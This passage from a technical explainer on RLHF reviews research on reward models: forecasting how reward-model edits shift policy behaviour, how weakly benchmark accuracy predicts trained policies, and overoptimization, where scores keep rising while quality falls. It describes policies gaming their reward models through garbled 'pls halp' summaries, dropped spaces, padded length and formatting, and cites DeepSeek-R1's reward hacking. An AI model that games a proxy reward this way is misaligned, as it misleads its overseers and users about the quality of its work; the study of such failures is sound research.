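A further experiment used four public reward models with several starting policies. The one with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own score, but these didn't lead to a higher gold reward. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy, as another of the paper's theorems predicts, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly identical scores to another's.

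### Forecasting what a new reward model will change

The same covariance can predict what the policy will write. Let $f(y)$ be any measurable feature of a response, such as its length. After a small update that multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta A}$, where $A$ is its advantage and $\eta$ the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, the mean of the feature changes by about $\eta\, \text{Cov}(f, r)$. If someone replaces the reward model, the feature should shift, compared with a run on the old one, by

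$$\Delta \bar{f} \approx \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}(f,\, r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big],$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the step size and the number of steps. Suppose the three summaries above have 20, 30 and 50 words, and the new reward model adds one point to the excellent one. The covariance is 4.2, so the mean length should rise by $4.2\kappa$ words, although the edit had nothing to do with length as such.

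Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this formula in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, using forecasts they fixed before training. They took six copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had already had about 650 steps of RLOO, and retrained its reward model in eight ways. Each version raised or lowered the value of four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth version, the placebo, went through the same retraining without any intended change. Each copy then trained for 200 more steps with each reward model, for 54 runs in all.

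To make the forecast, the team sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy and scored them with all the reward models. A rule set in advance excluded two of the eight edits because their responses grew too long. The other six edits, with four features each, gave 24 changes to predict. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign for all six policies, and all 20 went in the predicted direction by the end of training.

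The forecast also explained 82 percent of the standardized change in headers, list markers and length. That figure partly reflects fitting, because the team estimated $\kappa$ for each feature from the results. In a stricter test, the team kept those values but switched to three reward models trained on more data or from another model family, and the forecast explained 66 percent. In a repeat with GRPO, it explained 75 percent after the team divided the scores by their standard deviation within each prompt.

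An alternative forecast, based on how far the score falls when someone deletes a feature from a response, explained only 50 percent in the main experiment. Nearly all of the shortfall was in length, where it explained 7 percent against 84. A reward model that scores headers more highly also gives higher scores to the long responses that tend to contain them, and deleting only the headers doesn't reveal this.

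Predicting quality was harder. Wang and colleagues used the formula to forecast the gap between the score and a gold reward from two stronger reward models. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the edits that looked best early on tended to end up worst. Equalizing the initial spread of the scores didn't prevent this reversal, which also occurred with GRPO. The three replacement reward models kept their predicted order throughout, but three is too few to show that ordinary upgrades avoid the reversal. These results all come from one small policy, and no people judged the responses.

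When the team varied the KL coefficient $\beta$ from 0.0025 to 0.01, the early response to an edit stayed about the same, at 0.12 to 0.15 formatting elements per step. But the response leveled off sooner and at a lower value when $\beta$ was higher.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

People usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works under PPO without a KL penalty. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each one in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. Accuracy correlated at 0.64 with the share of the possible gain in gold reward that the policy achieved. The correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, without training.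 Reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. All 90 pairings come from the same ten reward models, which differ mainly in label noise, so the correlation could easily be lower among the more varied reward models that people choose between.

For PPO, a reward model's accuracy best predicted the outcome of training when the test compared top-ranked responses with middling ones, which makes sense because training moves the policy toward top-ranked responses. Testing on responses from the policy's own model didn't consistently improve the prediction, even though Razin and colleagues found that accuracy on other models' responses could be misleading.

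In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran PPO on Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chat model, with 17 reward models. In most categories of their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Before PPO, the chat model averaged 54.1 on nine tests of skills such as math and coding.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
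| Nine from the policy's own model family, with matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weak ones of the same kind | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
| Two from the same family, trained on other prompts | 65.6, 66.7 | 58.5, 57.0 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a poor policy, but among the nine good reward models the correlation between benchmark score and outcome was about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few runs. Ivison and colleagues had earlier found that the higher-scoring of two 13-billion-parameter reward models didn't produce a better policy. The reward models scored 61.0 and 79.8 on the original RewardBench, and the resulting policies averaged 62.2 and 61.6.

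The reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy come from the same base model but went through different fine-tuning. A reward model built on one may give the other's responses scores that are too close together, or rank them less accurately, and we can't tell which from the benchmark scores. The same reward models did very well at best-of-n sampling, where Malik and colleagues found that performance had a correlation of 0.87 with benchmark scores across 113 reward models. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, so the distance between their scores doesn't matter.

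Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) provide the most favorable evidence for accuracy in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used nine reward models to train versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then collected 12,190 votes on the trained policies through Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models. Accuracy on human preferences best predicted the votes. Their evaluations reached a correlation of 0.77 with the votes, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them.

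But Frick and colleagues trained with DPO. For each prompt, the reward model ranked 16 responses, and DPO trained on the top one and a randomly chosen lower one. Moving the scores closer together without changing their order would have produced the same training data, so this experiment couldn't have detected an effect of reward variance. They also compared many metrics on only nine outcomes, which probably makes the best metric look somewhat better than it is.

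For PPO, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of only 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37 between reward models' scores on three benchmarks of personal preference and the performance of the policies trained with them. Together, these results support using accuracy to rule out bad reward models, but they give little reason to pick the top model on a leaderboard over a decent one from the policy's own family.

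### Reading the slope

The covariance formula also gives the slope of the reward curve. If the feature $f$ is the score itself, its covariance with the score is its variance, so a small update raises the mean score on a prompt by about $\eta\sigma_r^2$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the scores. If $f$ is the gold reward, with standard deviation $\sigma_g$ and correlation $\rho$ with the score, the gain is $\eta\rho\sigma_r\sigma_g$. Whitening divides both by roughly $\sigma_r$:

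| | Rise in score | Rise in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Without whitening | $\eta\sigma_r^2$ | $\eta\rho\sigma_r\sigma_g$ |
| With whitening | $\eta\sigma_r$ | $\eta\rho\sigma_g$ |

A steep early curve therefore indicates that the reward model gives the policy's current responses widely spread scores. The curve would be just as steep if $\rho$ were zero and the score had nothing to do with quality. With whitening, the spread of the scores does not affect how fast the gold reward rises early on, apart from the effects of noise and uneven prompts. Two reward models can then improve the policy equally fast even if one produces a curve several times steeper than the other.

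A flat curve is harder to interpret, but scoring about 16 responses from the starting policy to each of a few hundred prompts can narrow down the cause. If scores vary a lot between prompts but hardly at all among responses to the same prompt, the reward model gives this policy little to learn from, and a reward model from the same model family as the policy may do better. If the responses are nearly identical, no reward model could separate them, and a higher sampling temperature may help. If scores vary widely within prompts, their spread isn't the problem, and it makes more sense to check the learning rate and the value model.

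## When the score rises and quality does not

Early in PPO training, higher scores usually come with better responses. If training continues long enough, quality can level off or fall while the score keeps climbing. This is *overoptimization*, and a plot of the score alone can't show it.

### Human ratings at different amounts of drift

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested this with human judges. They trained several policies with PPO against one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and varied the KL coefficient $\beta$, so that some policies drifted much further than others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones, and the team checked the reward model's predictions against the labelers' preferences.

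The drift was very sensitive to the coefficient:

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | KL from the supervised model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

At low KL, labelers judged that the summaries improved. As the policies drifted further, labelers' preference for the summaries fell further and further below the reward model's predictions. Eventually, their actual preference decreased as the predicted preference increased.

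Stiennon and colleagues also printed summaries from a policy that had drifted 250 nats. For a post about a broken fridge, the summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends with "pls halp". The summary of a post about taking up gymnastics has the same misspelled "postponees" and the same run of question marks. The policy had found a few phrases that scored well and reused them across posts, though the researchers note that the summaries still give the rough gist of each post.

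The reward model's training data probably explain much of this. They included summaries from earlier optimized policies, but none of those policies had drifted more than about 3.2 nats from its supervised starting point. The reward model then scored text from policies that had drifted 19 or 250 nats.

The team then collected new labels, including about 8,300 comparisons between summaries from the policies at 9.4 and 19.0 nats, and trained another reward model on all the data. PPO against the new reward model, with $\beta$ at 0.05, produced a policy with a drift of 18 nats, and labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. The new reward model also benefited from better settings and cleaner data, so the extra comparisons may not account for all of the improvement.

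A reward model can also agree less with labelers after PPO without any overoptimization, because two good summaries are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers on 69.7 percent of pairs from the supervised model of that size and 62.3 percent of pairs from the PPO model. Labelers also agreed less with each other, at 70.8 percent for the supervised model's pairs and 60.4 percent for the PPO model's, although the last figure has a standard error of 5.9 points.

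### A scaling law for the peak

Human labels are too expensive for the hundreds of measurements needed to trace such a curve precisely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model, whose score served as the gold reward:

1. The gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, came from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold reward always counted as preferred.
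2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.
3. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against each small reward model, without a KL penalty, and tracked both the score and the gold reward.

Afterward they shifted both scales so that the starting policy averaged zero, and set the variance of the gold reward to 1. The gold reward rose at first and later fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, this formula fitted it well:

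$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

Both coefficients come from fitting the curve, and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$. The first term is a gain proportional to the distance from the starting policy. The second is a loss that grows slightly faster than the distance, so it eventually exceeds the gain. The formula gives an infinite slope at $d = 0$, and Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold there.

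To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d - \beta_{\text{RL}} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}.$$

Substituting this back gives a peak gold reward of $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d^*$. For example, if $\alpha_{\text{RL}} = 0.6$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.2$, the peak is at $d^* = e^2 \approx 7.4$, where the KL is about 55 nats and the gold reward is 1.48. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the score, but at higher KL it grew roughly in proportion to $d$. The table is based on an assumed rise of 0.7 in the score for each unit of $d$.

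| KL (nats) | $d$ | Score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.29 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.0 | 1.39 |
| 225 | 15 | 10.5 | 0.88 |
| 400 | 20 | 14.0 | 0.02 |

The score rises in every row. By 400 nats it has reached 14, but the policy is hardly better than when it started.

The top of the gold curve is broad. Whatever the coefficients, a policy at half the peak KL has 95 percent of the peak gain, and one at twice the peak KL still has 92 percent. In the example, the gold reward drops by only 0.08 between 55 and 100 nats, which is hard to distinguish from noise even with several hundred prompts. The gold reward returns to its starting level at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the peak KL.

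Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly linearly. By the formula, if quality peaks at step 1,000, it should fall back to its starting level by around step 2,700. The score would rise at a nearly constant rate throughout.

### Bigger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models delayed the decline. Gao and colleagues could use one value of $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ for all sizes, while $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell smoothly with parameter count. The peak depends exponentially on the ratio of the two, so a small change in either can shift it a lot. In the example, lowering $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ by a tenth, from 0.20 to 0.18, moves the peak from 55 to 106 nats and raises the peak gold reward from 1.48 to 1.86.

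More comparisons also helped, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing, and repeating the same data barely helped. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons.

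Gao and colleagues compared policies of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's, and the gap between score and gold reward was nearly the same for both.

For best-of-n sampling, the formula is $d(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}} d)$. The researchers chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL of about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Stiennon and colleagues also saw this, but found that people judged PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally good when their average scores matched. A KL of 10 nats is therefore large for best-of-n but small for PPO, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't apply to the other.

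### Two failed runs with high penalized reward

Huang and colleagues read summaries from the two 1-billion-parameter runs that GPT-3.5 had judged poorly despite their high penalized reward. They found that the policy had stopped putting spaces between words. One summary begins "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

KL penalties of 2.5 and 4.25 points didn't prevent this, even though they corresponded to large drifts of about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model. At 50 nats, a typical response is about $e^{50}$, or $5 \times 10^{21}$, times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. The responses had at most 53 tokens, so the drift averaged at least about 0.9 nats per token.

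Part of the problem may have existed before PPO began. Huang and colleagues also checked how often their reward models and GPT-3.5 preferred the same summary in existing comparisons. The largest reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 77 percent of the time and the middle size 73 percent, but the smallest agreed only about 40 percent of the time. A policy that closely followed one of the smallest reward models could therefore do badly with GPT-3.5 as the judge, even without drifting far. The missing spaces are a separate failure that can be detected without a judge.

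### A plateau instead of a collapse

Gold reward can level off instead of falling, as it did when Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies with RLOO, not PPO, in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. (This is a different team from the one that forecast the effects of reward-model edits.) They paired two policies, built on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, with two reward models built on the same base models, and ran each of the four combinations for 600 steps with three random seeds. The gold reward was the average score from two 8-billion-parameter reward models. All scores were put on a common scale, where one unit is the standard deviation of scores among the starting policies' responses.

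Their *capture index* is the share of the score gain that the gold reward doesn't match:

$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in score}}.$$

If the score rises by 2 units and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4. An index above 1 means that the gold reward has fallen below its starting level. These are the values at step 600:

| Policy | Qwen reward model | Llama reward model |
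|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Llama | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Between 41 and 66 percent of the score gain had no matching gain in the gold reward. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher percentages for the Llama policy to its weaker starting point, which they think left less real quality for training to gain. That explanation is plausible but untested.

The averages don't show how the index changed during training. In the first run with the Qwen policy and Qwen reward model, it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so nearly all of the score gain after that point was unmatched by a gain in gold reward. Across the main runs, the gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

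In the one combination where the team reports a direct comparison, the final policy was still better than the starting one. Two Gemma 4 models, acting as judges, preferred the trained Qwen policy's responses over the starting policy's 66.6 percent of the time. Someone who looked only at the score would have overestimated the improvement and trained for 200 steps too long, but wouldn't have ended up with a worse policy overall than they started with. An average can hide specific damage, though, such as a policy learning to invent facts.

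The DeepSeek-R1 report describes a clearer decline, in training with GRPO. It includes a plot in which the reward from the helpfulness reward model rises while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, gets worse. The developers call this reward hacking and blame biases in the reward model, which is why they used that reward for only the last few hundred steps of the final model's training. The plot shows that a model can get worse at a skill its reward model wasn't built to judge, even as the reward rises. It doesn't show that people liked the model's general responses less.

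### Selection on noise

The simplest cause of a gap between score and quality needs no unusual text at all. Suppose the score is $s = g + e$, where $g$ is the gold reward and $e$ is an independent random error. Responses with the highest scores tend to have both high quality and lucky errors. If both parts follow normal distributions and $e$ averages zero, the expected gold reward of a response with score $s$ is

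$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[g] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[g]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(g)}{\text{Var}(g) + \text{Var}(e)}.$$

If quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5, the fraction is 2/3. A response that scores 3 points above average is therefore only 2 points better on average, and the other point is error. Gao and colleagues prove that the formula holds exactly for normally distributed errors and approximately for errors confined to a very small range.

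Under these conditions, the gold reward always rises with the score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues saw it fall in their experiments, so they conclude that either the errors had a different distribution or some other effect was involved.

The rising capture index in Wang and colleagues' run also supports this. If training merely selected on noise with fixed variances, the index would stay at $\text{Var}(e)/(\text{Var}(g)+\text{Var}(e))$ throughout training. Its increase from 0.07 to 0.39 means that the score became a worse predictor of gold reward as the policy changed.

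### Text unlike the training data

A reward model can be accurate on the responses in its training data and wrong about those that PPO later produces. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, even where that stops being true.

Suppose a summary's quality rises by 0.1 points per word up to 40 words and then falls at the same rate. The reward model was trained only on summaries of 20 to 40 words, so it adds 0.1 points per word at any length.

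| Words | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 0 |
| 60 | 3 | −1 |

This reward model would rank every pair of held-out summaries correctly if they came from the same range of lengths. The error appears only once the policy writes summaries longer than 40 words, and the score curve has no kink at that point. Gao and colleagues expect that failures like this cause most of the decline in their experiments, although they didn't isolate them.

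If unfamiliar text is the problem, new comparisons between the policy's current responses should help, as they may have done for Stiennon and colleagues. The scaling law gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose the same total distance $d$ is divided into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward increases by

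$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k.$$

In the worked example, splitting the 55-nat run into two rounds would add about 1.0 to the gold reward of 1.48. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and it must fail for large $k$ because it implies unlimited improvement as the rounds get shorter. Extra rounds also wouldn't remove the part of the gap caused by selecting on ordinary noise.

### Rare large errors

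Errors can also cause quality to decline when most are small but a few are huge. The distribution of such errors has *heavy tails*, and the shrinkage formula no longer applies.

Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 99 percent of responses and 5 for the other 1 percent. The table compares this error with a normally distributed error that has the same overall variance.

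| Score | Expected quality, normal errors | Expected quality, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

Up to a score of 3, the reward model with rare large errors predicts quality better, because its typical errors are smaller. But a score of 5 or 6 nearly always comes from a large error, because responses good enough to earn it are very rare. Responses that get such scores are therefore little better than average.

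A test on typical responses would barely detect reward-model errors that affect only one response in a hundred, but PPO tends to find them if they follow a pattern that the policy can learn. If a phrase like "pls halp" repeatedly earns a high score, training can make it more common across responses. An error that depends on the exact wording of a single response is harder to exploit, because the policy rarely writes the same response twice.

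### When quality need not fall

Gold reward doesn't always decline as the reward model's score rises. If the reward model's errors are like ordinary noise and stay that way as the policy changes, gold reward keeps rising with the score. It also keeps rising if the highest-scoring responses the policy can learn to write are the best ones, even if the reward model makes mistakes elsewhere.

Training may also end before the peak. Stiennon and colleagues' final policies drifted 18 nats at 1.3 billion parameters and 14 nats at 6.7 billion, and labelers preferred both to the human-written summaries. A better reward model moves the peak further away, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit in best-of-n sampling from training reward models on more comparisons. With 64 responses to choose from, the average capture index fell from 0.42 with 5,000 comparisons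 to 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000.

The reward curve doesn't show how far a run is from the peak in quality, because the score rises both before and after it. The KL divergence doesn't reliably show this either. Huang and colleagues' policies wrote unreadable text at 50 to 85 nats, whereas some of Wang and colleagues' runs reached 64 nats without collapsing. One likely reason is response length. In the combination where responses grew most, they averaged 847 tokens by the end, and 64 nats spread over that many tokens is less than 0.1 nats per token.

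### Does the KL penalty help?

Gao and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty protects quality by training with several values of the KL coefficient $\beta$, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, the penalty gave a higher score but no measurable improvement in gold reward. It only made the policy stop drifting sooner, so it had the same effect on quality as *early stopping* (ending the run before the score has stopped rising). Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

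Wang and colleagues give the penalty more credit, attributing their plateau to the limit it puts on how far the policy can drift. As evidence, they report that the gold reward fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations with the penalty coefficient $\beta$ at 0.001, but by at most 0.007 with $\beta$ at 0.01 or 0.05.

This evidence is limited. The run at 0.001 was exploratory, and the team trained only one seed at each of the two higher values. The main runs, with $\beta$ at 0.005, had losses of up to 0.10, so the loss in the loosely penalized run was within their range. The penalty in the main runs was also weak. At $\beta = 0.005$, a drift of 64 nats lowers the penalized reward by only 0.32 standard deviations of the score.

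Other explanations for the plateau seem at least as likely. The peak in Gao and colleagues' law is so broad that a run can go well past it with little visible drop in gold reward. If the KL doubled between the peak at step 370 and the end at step 600, the law would predict that gold reward lost only 8 percent of its gain. The small policies may also have come close to the best responses they could write.

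The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If a penalty works like early stopping, it can prevent a collapse by halting the drift in time, but Gao and colleagues deny that a penalized policy is better than an unpenalized one at the same KL. To test this against Wang and colleagues' account, one could train with several penalty coefficients, using several seeds for each, and plot gold reward against KL. If all the runs fall on one curve, the penalty only determines where on that curve the policy ends up.

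A fixed penalty can also be too weak to stop the drift. If training ran to the exact maximum of the penalized reward, the policy would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.05, a one-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Suppose the reference model would write some response once in a million attempts. A policy that always writes it has a KL of 13.8 nats and incurs a penalty of 0.69 points. If the reward model overrates that response by more than this, the penalty won't stop the policy from exploiting the error. Scores from Huang and colleagues' largest reward models had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so an error of 0.69 isn't unusual.

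The right coefficient therefore depends on the size of the reward model's errors, which is unknown when training starts. Early stopping has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide when to stop. But it doesn't require a new run for each setting, because one unpenalized run with saved checkpoints covers a range of KL values, and people can compare the checkpoints afterward.

### A gold reward model is not a person

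Most of the precise curves come from experiments in which no person judged the responses, so one could object that they only show one neural network's scores diverging from another's.

Gao and colleagues' main finding does not depend on the labeler resembling a person. Their gold reward model produced all the labels, so it was the correct standard by construction. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn from a labeler, predict that labeler's choices, and still lead PPO to responses that the same labeler would rate lower. Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall in ratings from real people, though with far fewer measurements.

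The numbers are less likely to hold when people supply the labels. The gold reward model never contradicted itself, whereas Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed only 72 percent of the time. A reward model trained on human labels would probably need more than 2,000 comparisons to beat guessing. The large and small reward models also all used the GPT-3 architecture, so they may overrate the same kinds of response. If they do, the gold reward rises along with the score, and the measured overoptimization is too small.

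One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows how fallible a gold reward can be. A reward model with 12 million parameters picks the best of $n$ answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| $n$ | Selected answer | Score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, with an explanation | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, with an explanation | 0.95 | 0.55 |

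The small reward model scores the tornado far above the sponge, which is the usual answer to the riddle. The gold reward model correctly scores the sponge above the tornado, but it scores the pothole higher still. Judged by the gold reward, selecting from 30,000 answers improved the result, though many people would disagree.

Wang and colleagues checked their gold reward more thoroughly. It combines two reward models from different families, which agreed on 91.4 percent of 444 test pairs. Three judges from other families agreed with the combined reward on 85 to 87 percent of the pairs on which they reached a verdict. The plateau is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one gold reward model. However, all of these judges are language models, and they could share a bias toward confident or well-organized answers that a careful reader wouldn't prefer.

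Gao and colleagues point out that human labelers sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they intended. The paper's experiments exclude this problem because the gold reward model's labels are correct by definition. In a real PPO run, the problem exists alongside any mismatch between the reward model and the labelers, so a policy could score well on the reward model and win the labelers' approval, yet still give answers that turn out to be wrong when someone relies on them.

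## Which behaviors earn the extra score

When the score rises more than quality does, some property of the responses must account for the difference. In published experiments, it is often something ordinary, such as longer answers, more headers and bullet points, or confident detail. A reward model can learn to favor such a property if it was common among the preferred answers in the comparison data, even if it wasn't why they were preferred.

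### From a correlation to a habit

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) checked how often the preferred answer was the longer one in three public datasets. It was longer in 55.7 percent of comparisons in WebGPT (people's judgments of long answers to questions), 59.6 percent in a set of Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1 percent in RLCD, a synthetic set of assistant conversations.

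Training can turn a small preference for longer answers into a near-certainty that the policy writes them. In WebGPT, the longer answer is preferred 55.7 percent of the time. If a reward model learns only this preference, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the longer answer scores $\log(0.557/0.443) = 0.23$ points higher, which describes the data correctly. If the reference model writes a long and a short answer equally often, then with Singhal and colleagues' KL coefficient of 0.04, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies the odds of the long answer by $e^{0.23/0.04}$, or about 300. It therefore writes the long answer 99.7 percent of the time. Real runs move toward this optimum but stop before reaching it.

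The covariance formula implies that length grows in training if longer responses to the same prompt tend to score higher, whatever the reason. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between length and score among eight responses to the same prompt, and found averages of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack Exchange and 0.67 on RLCD. These correlations are surprisingly high, given that the preference labels favor longer responses only slightly.

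Length seems to earn extra score partly because it is easy for the reward model to learn. The team tracked the gap between the two answers' scores in each comparison during reward-model training, and most gaps stayed near zero. The large gaps mostly favored the longer answer, even among comparisons where the model scored the rejected answer higher.

Removing the bias toward longer answers from the preference data helped only in some cases. The team discarded comparisons until, for any given difference in length, the longer and shorter answers won equally often. On RLCD, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. The method worked on Stack Exchange, where PPO against a reward model trained on the balanced data produced answers averaging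 148 tokens, shorter than the starting policy's 203. Simulated judges preferred these answers to the ordinary PPO policy's 57 percent of the time.

### Length

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of a rise in score goes with length by sorting responses from before and after PPO into 20-token length buckets and comparing scores within each bucket. In a hypothetical example with two buckets, 80 percent of answers before PPO are short and score 0, and the rest are long and score 1. After PPO, 20 percent are short and score 0.1, and 80 percent are long and score 1.1. The mean score rises from 0.2 to 0.9, but answers of a given length gain only 0.1. The other 0.6 points come from the shift toward long answers.

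These are the results for 7-billion-parameter Llama policies:

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain left at similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2 percent figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers after PPO were as short as those before it, which leaves few answers of similar length to compare. With three times the KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the share was still only 15 percent. The Stack Exchange policy started close to the length limit, so it had less room to raise its score by writing more. The method also counts gains from anything that tends to come with length, such as an extra example or a useful caveat, as gains from length.

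The team then removed the reward model and ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. The simulated judges preferred this policy to the starting one 56 percent of the time on WebGPT, 59 percent on Stack Exchange and 64 percent on RLCD. They preferred ordinary PPO to the starting policy 58, 58 and 63 percent of the time. A bias toward length in the judges can't fully explain these results. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting policy gave even longer answers than the length reward did, but won only 48 and 52 percent of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped by ruling out repetitive filler, so the policy added description instead.

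A length reward helps only early in training. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, ran PPO with a reward equal to the number of words divided by 100, with no target length, and tracked the score from a 34-billion-parameter gold reward model. The gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, then fell steadily while the length reward kept rising. They point out that Singhal and colleagues trained for at most 400 steps, which may be why the length reward looked so effective in that earlier experiment.

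More recent estimates give length a smaller part, though they measure something else. In the RLOO runs behind the capture index, Wang and colleagues asked how much of the *unmatched gain* goes with length, meaning the part of the rise in score that the gold reward doesn't share. Their three random seeds produced answers of different lengths to the same prompt at the same step. From these differences the team estimated how fast the score and the gold reward each change with the logarithm of length. The slopes are in standard deviations:

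| Policy and reward model | Tokens, start to step 600 | Score slope | Gold slope | Share of unmatched gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Qwen | 224 to 420 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 22% |
| Qwen, Llama | 218 to 847 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 30% |
| Llama, Qwen | 224 to 308 | 0.11 | −0.05 | 14% |
| Llama, Llama | 218 to 553 | 0.14 | −0.07 | 22% |

For the Qwen policy with the Llama reward model, the slopes differ by 0.10 and the logarithm of length grew by 1.36. The product, about 0.14 standard deviations, is 30 percent of the unmatched gain. According to the gold slopes, longer answers from the Qwen policies were slightly better, while longer answers from the Llama policies were slightly worse, so the team conjectures that the Llama policies were padding. These findings are all correlational, and some of the effect attributed to length may come from the formatting in long answers.

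The labels in this experiment favored the shorter response in 55.6 percent of comparisons. On the starting policies' responses, the score and the gold reward changed with length at nearly the same rate, so a check of these reward models for length bias before training would have found almost none. A gap between the two rates appeared only on the responses that training produced.

### Headers, bullet points and lists of resources

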